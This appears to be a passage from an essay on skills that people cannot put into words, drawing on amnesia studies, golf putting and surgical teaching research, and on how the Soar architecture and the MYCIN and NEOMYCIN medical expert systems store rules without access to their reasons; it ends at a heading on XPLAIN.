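The patient known as H.M. could learn a skill without remembering that he had learned it. In 1953, surgeons trying to control his epilepsy removed parts of both medial temporal lobes, and afterwards he could not form new lasting memories of facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a shape while he could see his hand only in a mirror. *The Nature of Amnesia* reports that his errors decreased over three days, although he did not consciously remember doing the test. His IQ was above average and his language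 and perception were normal, so a general mental decline can't explain the forgetting.

Later studies found the same result in more people. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993), in *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease*, tested patients with Alzheimer's disease and patients with amnesia. Both groups remembered the sessions poorly but learned mirror tracing as well as healthy people did and kept the skill from one day to the next. H.M. still had the skill after a year. The patients could also trace a different pattern, so they had learned more than a fixed series of hand movements.

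Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 amnesic patients and 66 healthy people on rotor pursuit, in which a person tries to keep a pointer on a moving target. All 28 patients learned the task normally. One, known as Boswell, had among the most severe impairments ever reported in learning facts and events of any kind.

Neal Cohen and Larry Squire extended the finding beyond hand movements in 1980. Their amnesic patients learned to read mirror-reversed words at a normal rate and kept the skill for at least three months. Cohen and Squire described the result in Ryle's terms, as a dissociation between knowing how and knowing that.

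H.M. couldn't remember having practised, which is a different problem from the typist's inability to describe what the fingers do. A healthy volunteer who remembers every session might be no better than H.M. at explaining how to steer a pencil while watching it in a mirror. H.M. also didn't begin with a lasting fact that practice turned into a skill. The amnesia studies show that a skill can build up without a lasting record of facts or events. This makes it more plausible that typists never memorised the keyboard, but it doesn't show what practice does to a fact that someone already has.

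The studies are also compatible with Anderson's claim that learning starts from facts, because H.M. could understand instructions and keep them in mind while he worked. In 2013, Jason Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer emphasised that he needed these instructions each time. They argued that he had gained greater precision of movement, but that a skill also includes knowing what to do, which they considered knowledge of facts.

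### Golfers who think about their putting

Unlike most typing, putting leaves time to think. In 2001 the psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked novice and expert golfers how people putt in general and what they remembered of particular putts they had just made. The experts described putting in general at length but remembered less about individual putts than the novices did. Beilock and Carr took this as a sign that experts putt without attending to each step, and so remember little of each putt.

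A golfer who can't remember the last putt has not lost any knowledge of how to putt. The golfer lacks a memory of one event, and probably never stored that event in any detail.

Beilock and Carr also studied choking, in which a skilled performer does badly under pressure. Some psychologists thought pressure distracts people from the task, while others thought it makes them attend too closely to movements they normally don't monitor. According to Scientific American, Beilock and Carr trained 54 novices in putting. One group practised normally, another practised while doing a distracting second task, and a third practised in front of a video camera after being told that a golf professional would assess them.

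According to Discover's *Why we crack under pressure*, only the camera group did as well under pressure as without it. Practising with distractions did not protect people from choking, which suggests that distraction was not the problem. Beilock and Carr also trained people to do a form of arithmetic with letters of the alphabet, and these people did not choke. Attention to movement may therefore explain choking in putting but not in mental skills.

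These golfers had trained only for the experiment. Air & Space's *The Science of Choking Under Pressure* reports that experts in Beilock's laboratory were about 20 per cent less accurate on putts of three to five feet when she offered money and brought in an audience. Because she made both changes together, the figure doesn't show which one reduced accuracy, or whether attention was responsible.

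Gray's (2011) review reports that experts perform worse when they attend to the movement, whereas less skilled people perform worse when their attention is drawn away from it. This fits Fitts's stages of skill learning. Gray had also tested what expert baseball batters noticed about their own movements in a simulated batting task. When a tone sounded, they had to say whether the bat was moving up or down. He expected them to make more mistakes when they were batting well and fewer during a slump, when they would be watching themselves. Human Kinetics' *Pressure for flawless performance creates distractions* cites the study as evidence for this view. If he is right, batters can regain some ability to report their movements, but they tend to do so when they are playing badly.

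Describing a movement afterwards may also make it harder to repeat. The University of Michigan's *Over-thinking and motor skills* reports an experiment that Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson (not the author of ACT) published in 2008. Eighty golfers practised an unfamiliar putt until they could sink it three times in a row. Some then described in detail what they had done, while the others spent the same time on an unrelated verbal task. According to Live Science's *Golf Tip*, the description took five minutes, and the golfers who gave one needed twice as many attempts when they tried the putt again.

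Describing the putt harmed the more skilled golfers' performance but made no difference to the less skilled golfers. The more skilled group were only intermediate players, so the experiment provides little evidence about professionals. In the University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?*, Michael Anderson cautions that professionals with a lot of practice in talking about their technique might be less affected. He and Flegal did not test for lasting effects.

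Flegal and Anderson suggested that memory for facts and memory for skills compete, so using one interferes with the other. The golfers may instead have described their putt slightly wrongly and then tried to follow the description. Either way, they could report something about their skill, but reporting it made them putt worse for a while.

### What surgeons leave out

A cricothyrotomy is an emergency operation in which a surgeon makes an opening in the front of the neck so that the patient can breathe. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much of the procedure experts left out when they taught it. Researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching and compared what they said with a list of 46 steps. They made the list by interviewing three other surgeons using cognitive task analysis, a structured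 method in which an interviewer asks experts about each action and decision in turn.

| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average number left out | Share left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

The experts explained how to carry out an action only 13 per cent of the time. They also took part in the structured interview, where they described 44 per cent of the 46 steps before the interviewer prompted them and 66 per cent afterwards.

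The researchers attributed the omissions to automated knowledge, but their method cannot establish that. A teacher may leave out a step because it seems obvious, because there isn't time, or because that surgeon doesn't do it. A step that none of the interviewed surgeons could put into words would probably not be on the list, so the study could also underestimate how much experts fail to say. With only three experts, one unusually brief teacher would change the averages a lot.

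The experts recalled about ten of the missing steps when someone asked the right questions, so they still knew those steps as statements. The remaining third might be inaccessible or might be steps on which surgeons differ.

Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) note in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* that even expert surgeons do not perform this procedure very often. This is also a problem for the usual explanation, that years of repetition make knowledge automatic and so hard to report. Ordinary forgetting, or a lack of practice at explaining, might account for some of what these surgeons left out.

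Campbell and colleagues tested whether the recovered steps help learners. They interviewed six trauma surgeons, wrote teaching materials from the answers, and randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to those materials or the usual ones. The learners then operated on a model, and surgeons who did not know each learner's group scored them out of 19. The group with the new materials averaged 17.75 and the other group 15.14. The group with the new materials was also more confident, but did not do significantly better on a test of their knowledge of the procedure.

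The trial shows that interviewers can get useful instructions from experts, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that experts cannot put their knowledge into words. It is less reliable as a measure of how much those instructions improve surgery. The scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the teaching materials, so one group had in effect studied the list that the judges were using. That group also had a printed guide during practice, and its instructor was one of the six surgeons.

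### The case for deliberate control

Several philosophers and psychologists argue that experts continue to think about what they are doing. Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, argues that experts often think about their actions while performing well. Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and their colleagues propose that automatic processes handle much of the detail, while deliberate control sets the strategy and adjusts the action to the circumstances. They expect deliberate control to become more important as a task gets harder. Stanley and Krakauer's argument about H.M. also supports this view, because they count knowledge of what to do as part of the skill.

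Montero also doubts that laboratory tasks resemble the way experts think. A batter who must report the bat's direction when a tone sounds is attending to something the experimenter chose. If batting suffers, the batter may simply have been thinking about the wrong thing.

Some evidence for deliberate control comes from golf. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, more skilled and less skilled golfers said their thoughts aloud as they putted. Both groups reported more thoughts on harder putts, such as longer ones, and did not differ significantly in how many of their thoughts concerned the mechanics of the movement. If skill removed movement from awareness, the more skilled golfers should have reported fewer of these thoughts. The paper concludes that golfers improve by developing better ways to plan and analyse putts. But thoughts that accompany a putt don't necessarily control it, so this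 evidence is weaker than an experiment that changed golfers' thoughts and measured the effect on their putting.

The theory of deliberate control can explain why expert golfers could describe putting in general but not their last few putts. An easy putt leaves little to decide and so little to remember. The theory also helps explain why golfers who trained in front of a camera didn't choke as the others did. Their result suggests that self-conscious attention harms a practised movement mainly when that attention is unfamiliar, which fits Michael Anderson's caution about professionals who are used to discussing their technique.

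The idea that people can report what they control deliberately fits the surgeons less well. Deliberate control should be strongest in decisions, so decisions ought to be easy to report, yet the three experts left out a larger share of the decision steps than of the actions. But the list had only five decisions, and the experts may have been able to state them if asked.

The typing results are the hardest for the theory to explain. In the 2024 experiment, people had plenty of time and were under no pressure, yet only one in five could say where the U key was. The theory's defenders can reply that typists deliberately choose words and leave the keys to automatic processes, which is close to Logan and Crump's two-loop account. But then deliberate control stops at words, and typists can't extend it to the keys just by trying.

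## Soar: rules that a system learns but cannot read

When typists can't say where a key is, psychologists have to infer that something separates typing skill from what the typist can report. In Soar, a program that John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell began developing in the early 1980s, the separation is built in. Soar writes new rules for itself as it works. It has no way to read these rules, although a programmer can print and read them.

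Soar's developers were aiming at general intelligence and gave it a single way of learning, called chunking. In *Chunking in Soar*, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1986) analysed the mechanism and showed that it could also learn macro-operators, sequences of moves that a program can use as one unit.

### From an impasse to a rule

Soar treats every task as a search. It starts in one situation, applies operators (actions that turn one situation into another), and stops when it reaches a situation that satisfies its goal. Most of the work is choosing the next operator.

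As Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird explain in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (1989), Soar prepares for each choice by firing every rule that matches working memory, and repeats this until no more rules match. ACT, by contrast, has to pick one matching rule over another. Soar's rules only add information to working memory, including preferences that mark an operator as acceptable, as better or worse than another, or as rejected. A fixed procedure then uses the preferences to make the choice.

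Sometimes the preferences don't determine which operator to choose, and Soar reaches an impasse. It then sets up a subgoal and can use everything it knows to resolve the impasse. For example, it can try each operator on an imagined copy of the situation and compare the results. If it reaches another impasse while doing this, it sets up another subgoal inside the first.

Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, show how a rule comes out of this process with a diagram of lettered objects. An invented example with the same structure is easier to follow. A delivery robot can reach an office by lift or by ramp. Both are acceptable and no preference ranks one above the other, so Soar sets up a subgoal, where four rules fire:

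- **P1:** The parcel comes from a bank (A) and is for the accounts office (B), so it probably contains statements (G).
- **P2:** The robot is on the ground floor (C) and the office is on the third (D), so the climb is long (H).
- **P3:** The robot's battery is low (E) and the building has a lift (F), so the lift would save power (I).
- **P4:** The climb is long (H) and the lift would save power (I), so the lift is better than the ramp (J).

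J breaks the deadlock, and Soar builds a rule with J as its action. To find the condition, it works backwards through its record of which rules fired and what each one used. P4 produced J from H and I. Both of these arose inside the subgoal, so Soar goes back further and finds that P2 produced H from C and D, and that P3 produced I from E and F. These four facts were in working memory before the subgoal began, so the tracing stops there. P1 never comes up, because nothing that led to J used G. The finished rule, or chunk, is C & D & E & F → J:

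- IF the robot is on the ground floor, and the office is on the third floor, and the battery is low, and the building has a lift, THEN the lift is better than the ramp.

Soar also replaces some particular objects with variables, so the rule could apply to another robot in another building. According to *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a page of the current Soar manual, Soar adds each new rule to memory immediately. The next time the four facts hold, the rule fires before Soar makes the choice, and Soar takes the lift without reaching an impasse.

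Unlike a rule made by composition in ACT, a chunk covers a whole piece of problem solving and leaves out any steps that made no difference, such as P1. It also leaves out H and I, so when the robot now heads for the lift, working memory contains nothing about a long climb or saving power. P2, P3 and P4 still exist and could reconstruct that reasoning, but they fired in the subgoal, and the chunk prevents the impasse that would create that subgoal.

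Soar can also move from facts to rules, much as Anderson describes. Rosenbloom and colleagues describe work by Yost and Newell in which Soar learned new tasks from descriptions in simple English. It first turned the text into a description in working memory. Whenever it could not select the next step, it set up a subgoal and worked out the step from the description. Chunking turned each episode into a rule that produced the step directly, so Soar no longer had to consult the description.

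### What Soar can and cannot read

Soar's rules cannot examine each other, and Tambe and colleagues compare stored rules to compiled code. Soar's knowledge also cannot redirect the process that matches rules to working memory, which always runs to completion. Chunking adds rules, and in the original design it never changed or deleted existing ones. *Learning Fast and Slow* (Laird and Mohan, 2018) describes rule learning as automatic and outside the agent's control. An agent can affect what it learns only indirectly, by choosing which problems to work on.

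Soar can access the results of its rules, but not their conditions. When a rule fires, its result appears in working memory, where any other rule can use it as a premise. Soar can therefore use the conclusion that the lift is better than the ramp, but it can't determine which facts led to that conclusion or in what other situations the same rule would fire.

Rosenbloom and colleagues give an example of the trouble this can cause. Every chunk comes from a past episode, so when a rule puts something into working memory, Soar can take that as a sign that it has met the thing before in a similar situation. Suppose Soar once saw the nonsense word "gaf" in the first list of an experiment, and another time set a watch by pulling out the knob and turning it. Now it is setting the watch while trying to recall the list, and both "gaf" and the knob sequence appear in working memory. One rule depended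 on the list and the other on the watch, but Soar can't check which was which. It might infer from general knowledge that a word list is unlikely to include knob-turning, but other cases will be harder.

Soar can also combine features that never occurred together. If it saw a large ball in one situation and a green ball in a similar one, it may recall both at once and wrongly conclude that it has seen a large green ball.

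Anyone who printed the two rules from the watch example could clear up the confusion at a glance. Soar loses access to this knowledge as soon as it builds a rule, because of the form the knowledge takes.

### Correcting the decision

The robot's rule contains a mistake. P3 assumes that if a building has a lift, the lift is working, and the chunk inherits this assumption. If the lift breaks down, Soar will still prefer it to the ramp.

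Soar also won't reach an impasse when a mistaken rule gives a definite answer, because its decision procedure can detect missing or conflicting preferences but not wrong ones. The mistake has to show up in some other way, such as lift doors that never open.

Laird (1988), in *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar*, looked for a way to fix such errors when the program can neither analyse nor modify its old rules. His solution corrects decisions and leaves the stored rules unchanged. Soar reconsiders the choice in a subgoal and stores the outcome as a new rule that overrides the old one.

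Preferences make overriding possible, because a rejection always beats an acceptance. In the robot's case, the fresh reasoning might take account of an out-of-order notice and produce this rule:

- IF the lift has an out-of-order notice, THEN reject the lift.

The next time the robot faces the broken lift, both rules fire. The old one still ranks the lift above the ramp, but the lift is no longer a candidate, so Soar takes the ramp.

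Laird demonstrated the method for control knowledge (knowledge about what to choose) and presented extensions for other kinds of error. The method needed no change to Soar's design and could run alongside normal work.

The repair leaves the old rule unchanged, and it still fires. ACT weakens a rule that leads to an error, but in Soar the second rule has to cancel the mistaken rule's effect. The repair therefore works only in situations that match the second rule. If the lift breaks down and nobody puts up a notice, the robot will wait at the doors again.

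P3 is also still there, and new chunks learned from it can contain the same assumption. Soar may already have other chunks that depend on that assumption, perhaps for journeys to the second floor or from the basement. A programmer could search the rules for this mistake and correct them together. Soar can't search its rules, so it would probably discover each error only by making it.

Rosenbloom and colleagues describe earlier work in which a person advised Soar about which options were good. Soar used the advice to decide what to examine first, which shortened its search, but it still had to work out the answer for itself and learned the same rules as it would have without the advice. Unlike the driver who still heads for the closed bridge, Soar can change its behaviour, but it does so by adding an exception and leaving the old habit in place.

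### Learning that "gaf" was on the list

In early Soar, chunking was also the only way to store a fact for later. A rule can hold a fact in its action. When the rule fires, the fact appears in working memory, where other rules can use it. The hard part was giving the rule a useful condition.

Suppose Soar should remember that "gaf" was in the first list of the second experiment. It needs a rule that produces "gaf" when the question is about that list. The obvious method is to set up a subgoal that copies the word and returns the copy as its result. But when chunking traces what the copy depended on, it finds the original word and puts it in the condition:

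- IF the question is about list 1 of experiment 2, and "gaf" is in working memory, THEN put "gaf" in working memory.

This rule can recall the word only when the word is already present. Rosenbloom and colleagues call this the data chunking problem. It is an extreme case of knowledge that a system can retrieve only with its original cue, because the cue is the word itself.

Their solution separates recognising the word from producing it. Soar first learns a rule that marks "gaf" as familiar whenever it appears. This is straightforward, since a recognition rule should have the word in its condition. Soar then builds the word out of letters, which it can already produce because its designers supplied all 26 at the start. It stops when it has built something familiar that it couldn't previously recall.

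Finding the right letters by trial and error would take a long time, so Soar uses the word in front of it to decide which letters to try first. It does this through preferences about which options are better or worse. Chunking ignores these preferences when it traces a result, on the grounds that they affect how quickly Soar finds an answer but not whether the answer is correct. The new rule's condition therefore doesn't include seeing the word, so Soar can use the rule to recall "gaf" when the word is not in view.

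To store an item in long-term memory, Soar has to rebuild it from parts it already knows rather than copy it, and its other knowledge can influence the result. Rosenbloom and colleagues connect this to the psychological theory that people reconstruct their memories. They also acknowledge that the working versions of their program ignored which list a word came from.

Facts about the world raise the opposite difficulty, because they are true in every situation. If the rules for facts such as "Fido is a dog" had no conditions, they would all fire constantly and flood working memory. Soar therefore learned a network of rules that distinguished objects by the letters of their names.

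In one example, Soar first learns that Fred is a cat. When it is given the name Fido, the network retrieves Fred, the first name it learned. Soar compares the two names, picks the third letter as a difference, and learns to reject Fred and retrieve Fido when that letter is "d". Retrieval takes more steps as Soar learns more names. To reach Carl, Soar first retrieves Fred, rejects it in favour of "cat" because of the second letter, and then rejects "cat" because of the third.

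The network worked, but even its designers wrote that "the problem solver must be put through a number of contortions" to learn facts from outside. Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990) later gave Soar a general ability to memorise by rote, but still treated memorising as a form of reconstruction.

### Separate memories for facts and events

By 1989, Rosenbloom and colleagues recognized that nobody starting from scratch would design a memory for events this way, but they still argued against rushing to add a separate one. A new mechanism can interfere with existing ones, and the number of possible interactions grows very quickly as mechanisms accumulate. They also thought that if they had added a separate memory at the outset, they would never have discovered that chunking leads to reconstruction.

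Soar's developers eventually added separate memories. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes three long-term memories: procedural memory for skills, semantic memory for facts and episodic memory for events. Working memory has one area for exchanging information with semantic memory and another for exchanging it with episodic memory.

An agent can now store a fact directly in semantic memory, without having to assemble it from letters or keep the original out of a rule's condition. But Laird and Mohan regard this direct storage as a temporary anomaly and want to replace it with an automatic mechanism, since rule learning is already automatic.

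Episodic memory gives Soar another chance to reason about its own behaviour. Laird and Mohan describe Rosie, a robotic agent built in Soar that has learned more than thirty puzzles and games from a human instructor. After completing a task for which it needed instruction, Rosie recalls and replays the experience and analyses why its actions succeeded. It can then apply what it learned to later problems, including different tasks that share some concepts or subgoals.

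The agent still cannot read its rules. But if it has a record of past events, it could learn something about a rule by looking back at what it did in different situations. This would give it a new description of the rule, based on the rule's effects, which could be wrong in cases the agent hasn't yet met.

### When a learned rule costs more than it saves

Chunking is useful because one rule replaces a whole search. But Soar has to compare its rules with working memory repeatedly, including rules that almost never fire. Each new rule adds to this work, so a system can end up slower than it was before it learned anything. Researchers call this the utility problem.

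Steven Minton, who studied it in a planning program called PRODIGY, gave a formula in 1988 for whether a learned rule is worth keeping:

Utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average matching cost

The average saving is the average time the rule saves when it applies, and the frequency is the share of tests on which it applies. Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds on 2 per cent of decisions and takes 5 milliseconds to test at every decision. It saves an average of 200 × 0.02 = 4 milliseconds per decision, so its utility is 4 − 5 = −1, and learning it makes decisions 1 millisecond slower on average. The utility would be zero if the rule applied to 2.5 per cent of decisions, or if it took 4 milliseconds to test.

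PRODIGY estimated these quantities for its own rules and discarded those that took more time than they saved. Minton tested it on stacking blocks, scheduling work in a machine shop and planning a robot's movements between rooms, and found that it solved problems faster with the rules it kept than with no learned rules. The original version of Soar couldn't do the same, because it had no way to examine or delete a rule.

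Tambe and colleagues studied how chunking affected eight Soar tasks. They counted the actions that Soar's rules carried out before and after learning, and measured the matching time per action. An overall speedup below 1 means Soar spent longer on matching after learning.

| Task | Chunks learned | Actions cut by a factor of | Time per action multiplied by about | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
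| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.5 | 7 | 0.99 |
| 2-Queens | 3 | 5.2 | 17 | 0.32 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 | 1.1 | 10.3 |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Water jug | 11 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Farmer | 14 | 11.1 | 2.2 | 5.0 |

Learning greatly reduced the number of actions in every task. But the magic-square task took four times as long after Soar had learned five rules, because each action took 25 times as long. The syllogisms task became ten times faster after Soar had learned ten rules.

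The slow tasks were the only four with this problem among the several dozen that researchers had tried in Soar. But they show that a system doesn't need thousands of rules to run into trouble, since three were enough in the 2-Queens task.

Tambe and colleagues call these rules expensive chunks and attribute the computation they require to the number of ways a condition can partly match. In one of their examples, a rule looks for a two-step path from the current position on a map. The current position is B, which connects to C, D and E, and both C and D connect to A. The matcher has to record the starting point, three possible first steps and two complete paths, six partial or complete matches in all. Longer paths produce many more matches. If every point connected to three others, a rule for ten-step paths would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, complete paths to find.

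A programmer who wrote such a rule by hand could notice the problem and rewrite it. Soar can't inspect its chunks, so Tambe and colleagues restricted the language in which it represents tasks and rules. An object can have only one value for each attribute, so B could no longer list C, D and E as its connections. Each condition then has at most one way to match. The ten-step rule has eleven conditions, one for the starting point and one for each step, so the matcher would record at most eleven matches.

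The restriction guarantees that no chunk will take a lot of computation to match, but learning may still not help. The restriction also makes some tasks harder to represent. Someone has to describe the map in another way, and Soar may then need several narrow rules where one broad rule was enough before.

In 1993 Robert Doorenbos reported on several learning systems, one of which had acquired 113,938 rules. The usual matching methods slowed down as the rules accumulated, so he changed the matcher to stop checking a rule's later conditions while nothing matches the earlier ones. Two of the systems could then learn more than 100,000 rules without a significant slowdown. With this change, a system can keep rules that seldom come close to firing, including old ones that a repair has overridden, without slowing down much, but a single rule with thousands of partial matches would still be slow.

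## MYCIN: medical rules stored without their reasons

MYCIN, a medical program built at Stanford University in the 1970s, could look up its own rules and print them in English, which Soar can't do. It advised physicians on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to give, using several hundred IF-THEN rules taken from medical experts. Its designers, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, chose a simple, uniform kind of rule partly so that the program could explain its advice, since they thought physicians would not accept it otherwise.

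MYCIN did well in formal evaluations, so its rules seemed suitable for teaching. Clancey (1979), in *Transfer of Rule-Based Expertise Through a Tutorial Dialogue*, described GUIDON, a program that discussed cases with medical students, generated teaching material from the rules and kept a model of what each student knew. But GUIDON couldn't explain why a rule was correct or why MYCIN processed a case in a certain order. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, traced both failures to information the rules never contained.

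### How MYCIN answered "why"

MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify the organism causing an infection, it collected all the rules that drew conclusions about the organism and tried them one by one. If a rule's condition depended on something MYCIN didn't know yet, finding that out became a new goal. Eventually it reached facts that it had to ask the physician for. Rule 543, slightly shortened, shows the format:

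- IF the infection is meningitis, and only circumstantial evidence is available, and the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, THEN the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

The numbers indicate how strongly the evidence supports each organism.

In one consultation, MYCIN prompted the user to state whether the patient was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The user typed WHY three times. The first reply was that the answer would help to establish whether the patient was immunosuppressed, the second that this would help to establish whether the patient had received corticosteroids, and the third that this mattered for identifying the organism. MYCIN displayed the relevant rule with each reply.

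When MYCIN requested information and the user asked "why," it gave the rule that needed the information and the conclusion that the rule would support. It couldn't explain why corticosteroids make *E. coli* a more likely cause of infection. These drugs weaken the immune system, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection, but Rule 543 leaves out these steps and links the drugs directly to the bacteria. Clancey noted that MYCIN didn't even contain a statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

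### The tetracycline rule

Clancey had first run into the problem in 1975, a few months after he joined the MYCIN project, when he wrote an essay about why one short rule was so hard to understand:

- IF the patient is less than 8 years old, THEN do not prescribe tetracycline.

Tetracycline is an antibiotic. In Clancey (1993), *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he recalled that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct. The missing argument goes like this:

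1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug settles in the child's growing bones, through a chemical process called chelation.
3. The child's permanent teeth become discoloured.
4. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
5. The physician should therefore not prescribe the drug.

The rule connects the first step to the last and leaves out everything in between. For this rule, MYCIN's method of explanation could therefore handle some questions and not others:

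| Question | What MYCIN could offer |
|---|---|
| Why do you need the patient's age? | The tetracycline rule, which uses it |
| Why did you rule out tetracycline? | The rule and the patient's age |
| What would the drug do to a child? | Nothing |
| Is the harm life-threatening? | Nothing |
| Why is the limit 8 and not 12? | Nothing |

The last question is a real one, because Clancey gave the limit as 7 when he quoted the rule in 1993. You can't tell from the rule alone which number is better, but someone who knows that it protects children's teeth could find out at what age the danger passes.

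The middle steps are missing because MYCIN could give advice without them. Chelation happens in much the same way from one young child to another, so there was no reason to test for it. Wallis and Shortliffe observed that MYCIN's rules were designed for efficiency and often omitted causes that experts knew. One rule recommended the antibiotic carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic, but didn't include the reason, which is that the two work better together against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. A physician who wanted to drop one of the drugs couldn't have learned from the rule that this would make the treatment less effective.

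When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, much like the surgeons who left out steps when they taught. Others gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that Clancey doubted they had consciously followed those steps in practice. He called the rules "compiled" only in the sense that someone could expand them into longer arguments, because the physicians might never have learned the causes in full.

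Someone who dials Mary's number out of habit once knew it as a fact, but a physician could learn the tetracycline rule from another physician without ever hearing about the drug's effect on teeth. The rule would be fully readable but would not include the reason for it.

Some rules need only a short justification. MYCIN had a rule that a male patient is not pregnant, which can be justified by reminding the listener of a familiar fact. Causal rules are harder to justify because there is always more detail to add. Explaining chelation, for example, soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey suggested that an explanation can stop when it reaches something the listener already accepts, such as the idea that physicians should avoid drugs that cause undesirable changes to the body.

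### A strategy hidden in the order of the clauses

GUIDON also had trouble teaching students how to approach a diagnosis, because the approach was hidden in the order of the clauses. Rule 535 connects alcoholism with two of the bacteria that cause meningitis. Its condition has five clauses, which MYCIN checked in order:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
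3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

The order of the five clauses makes no logical difference, because all of them have to be true. But MYCIN had to settle each clause before going on to the next. To settle the first, it tried all its rules about what infection the patient had. To settle the third, it tried all its rules about the type of meningitis. It considered particular bacteria only after that. About 40 rules began with the same three clauses, so MYCIN moved from infection to meningitis to bacterial meningitis to specific organisms. Starting with a broad category and narrowing it down is a sensible diagnostic strategy, but it wasn't written in any of the rules. MYCIN couldn't explain why it established that a patient had meningitis before it asked whether the meningitis was bacterial.

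The fourth clause instead saves the physician a pointless question, because it reflects the assumption that children are not alcoholics. Swapping the last two clauses would not change the rule's logical meaning, but MYCIN might then ask whether a child was an alcoholic.

A reader could also see a strategy where none existed. MYCIN tried rules 535 and 543 in numerical order, so it considered alcoholism before corticosteroids, but the numbers had no medical significance. A student watching the program could not tell whether the order of the two questions mattered.

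In his 1993 notes, Clancey questioned how much was gained by making such knowledge explicit. MYCIN had no understanding of alcoholism, so he asked why a separate rule that young patients are probably not alcoholics would have a more explicit meaning than an age clause in the right place. The separate rule might not give MYCIN any more understanding, but it would be easier to use and correct. Other rules could draw on it, and an author could change the age once instead of searching for every rule that contained it.

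### Exceptions and changes

A physician who knows why the tetracycline rule exists also knows when to break it. If a child has an infection that could be fatal and tetracycline is the best treatment available, treating the infection matters more than avoiding discoloured teeth. MYCIN's rule tested only the child's age, so someone would have had to anticipate such cases and write another rule for them.

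Some exceptions are hard to anticipate. Clancey describes an outbreak in the San Francisco Bay Area of a type of meningitis that people normally caught by visiting the San Joaquin Valley. Unusual winds had carried the organisms to the Bay Area, so patients caught the disease without travelling. An expert could make sense of this, because the disease still developed in the usual way once the organisms reached someone. Clancey argues that a program with MYCIN's rules could not diagnose such a case, because it had no account of how the disease spreads.

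Missing reasons also make it hard to tell which rules depend on the same fact. Suppose another rule advised against tetracycline during pregnancy because the drug can affect the bones and teeth of a foetus. If chemists then developed a version that didn't settle in bone, both rules would need to change for the new drug. If the reasons were recorded, an author could search for every rule that depended on the drug settling in bone. Otherwise, the two rules share only the drug's name, which also appears in rules that have nothing to do with bone.

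Clancey found that people who hadn't written MYCIN's rules had difficulty modifying them. The meaning of a term could also change as the rules accumulated. "Significance", for example, came to cover both evidence of an infection and evidence that a laboratory culture was not contaminated. MYCIN could still give good advice with such a vague term, so its performance didn't reveal the problem.

Clancey thought the simple format was perhaps what made MYCIN such a success, because its developers could write and test rules quickly at a time when researchers knew little about how physicians reason. If the developers had needed a full causal account of every rule, they might have finished far fewer.

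### NEOMYCIN: a strategy stated once

In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger described a reorganised and extended version of MYCIN for teaching. This version separated the diagnostic strategy from the medical knowledge and expressed the strategy in meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules.

MYCIN already had a few meta-rules, but they mixed strategy with medical knowledge. One recommended trying rules about enterobacteriaceae before rules about another group of bacteria when the patient had a pelvic abscess. The unstated principle was to consider common causes first. Applying it this way would require a separate meta-rule for each type of infection, none of which would state the principle.

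NEOMYCIN's meta-rules did not name diseases. One, which came after a meta-rule about common causes, directed the program to pursue a disease's unusual causes if it had any. In Clancey's example of bacterial meningitis, the program looked up the causes labelled as unusual, which included listeria and a group called gram-negative rods, added them to its list of possibilities, and then investigated each one. A low white blood cell count would point to gram-negative rods, but the program, like a physician, first asked the broader question of whether the patient was a compromised host.

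The same meta-rule could work for any disease whose causes someone had labelled. An author could add a newly discovered cause without changing the strategy, or revise the strategy without rewriting dozens of medical rules. GUIDON also had more to teach because the new version, according to Clancey and Letsinger, covered when to consider a particular infectious disease and which competing diagnoses to keep in mind.

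Separating the strategy from the facts took many hours of discussion with MYCIN's original authors to work out what each clause was for. Clancey also warned that this approach could require experts to classify their own knowledge, and that they might need considerable help to do so. NEOMYCIN included some causal rules, but he counted it among the systems that didn't represent the underlying models that would justify their rules. It could state its strategy much better than MYCIN but didn't solve the tetracycline problem.

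Some of the strategy remained implicit too. When several diagnoses were possible, the order of the meta-rules made NEOMYCIN compare alternatives at the same level before it considered more specific versions of any one of them, but the reason for doing so was not recorded. Clancey could have added rules about when to use each meta-rule, but in 1993 he pointed out that this has drawbacks. For example, one meta-rule made NEOMYCIN ask general questions before specific ones. If the rule instead listed the exact circumstances in which a general question saves time, the program would need data on how common each finding was and whether the physician was in a hurry. It might also fail to ask a useful general question in an unforeseen situation.

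### XPLAIN: a program that keeps its derivation

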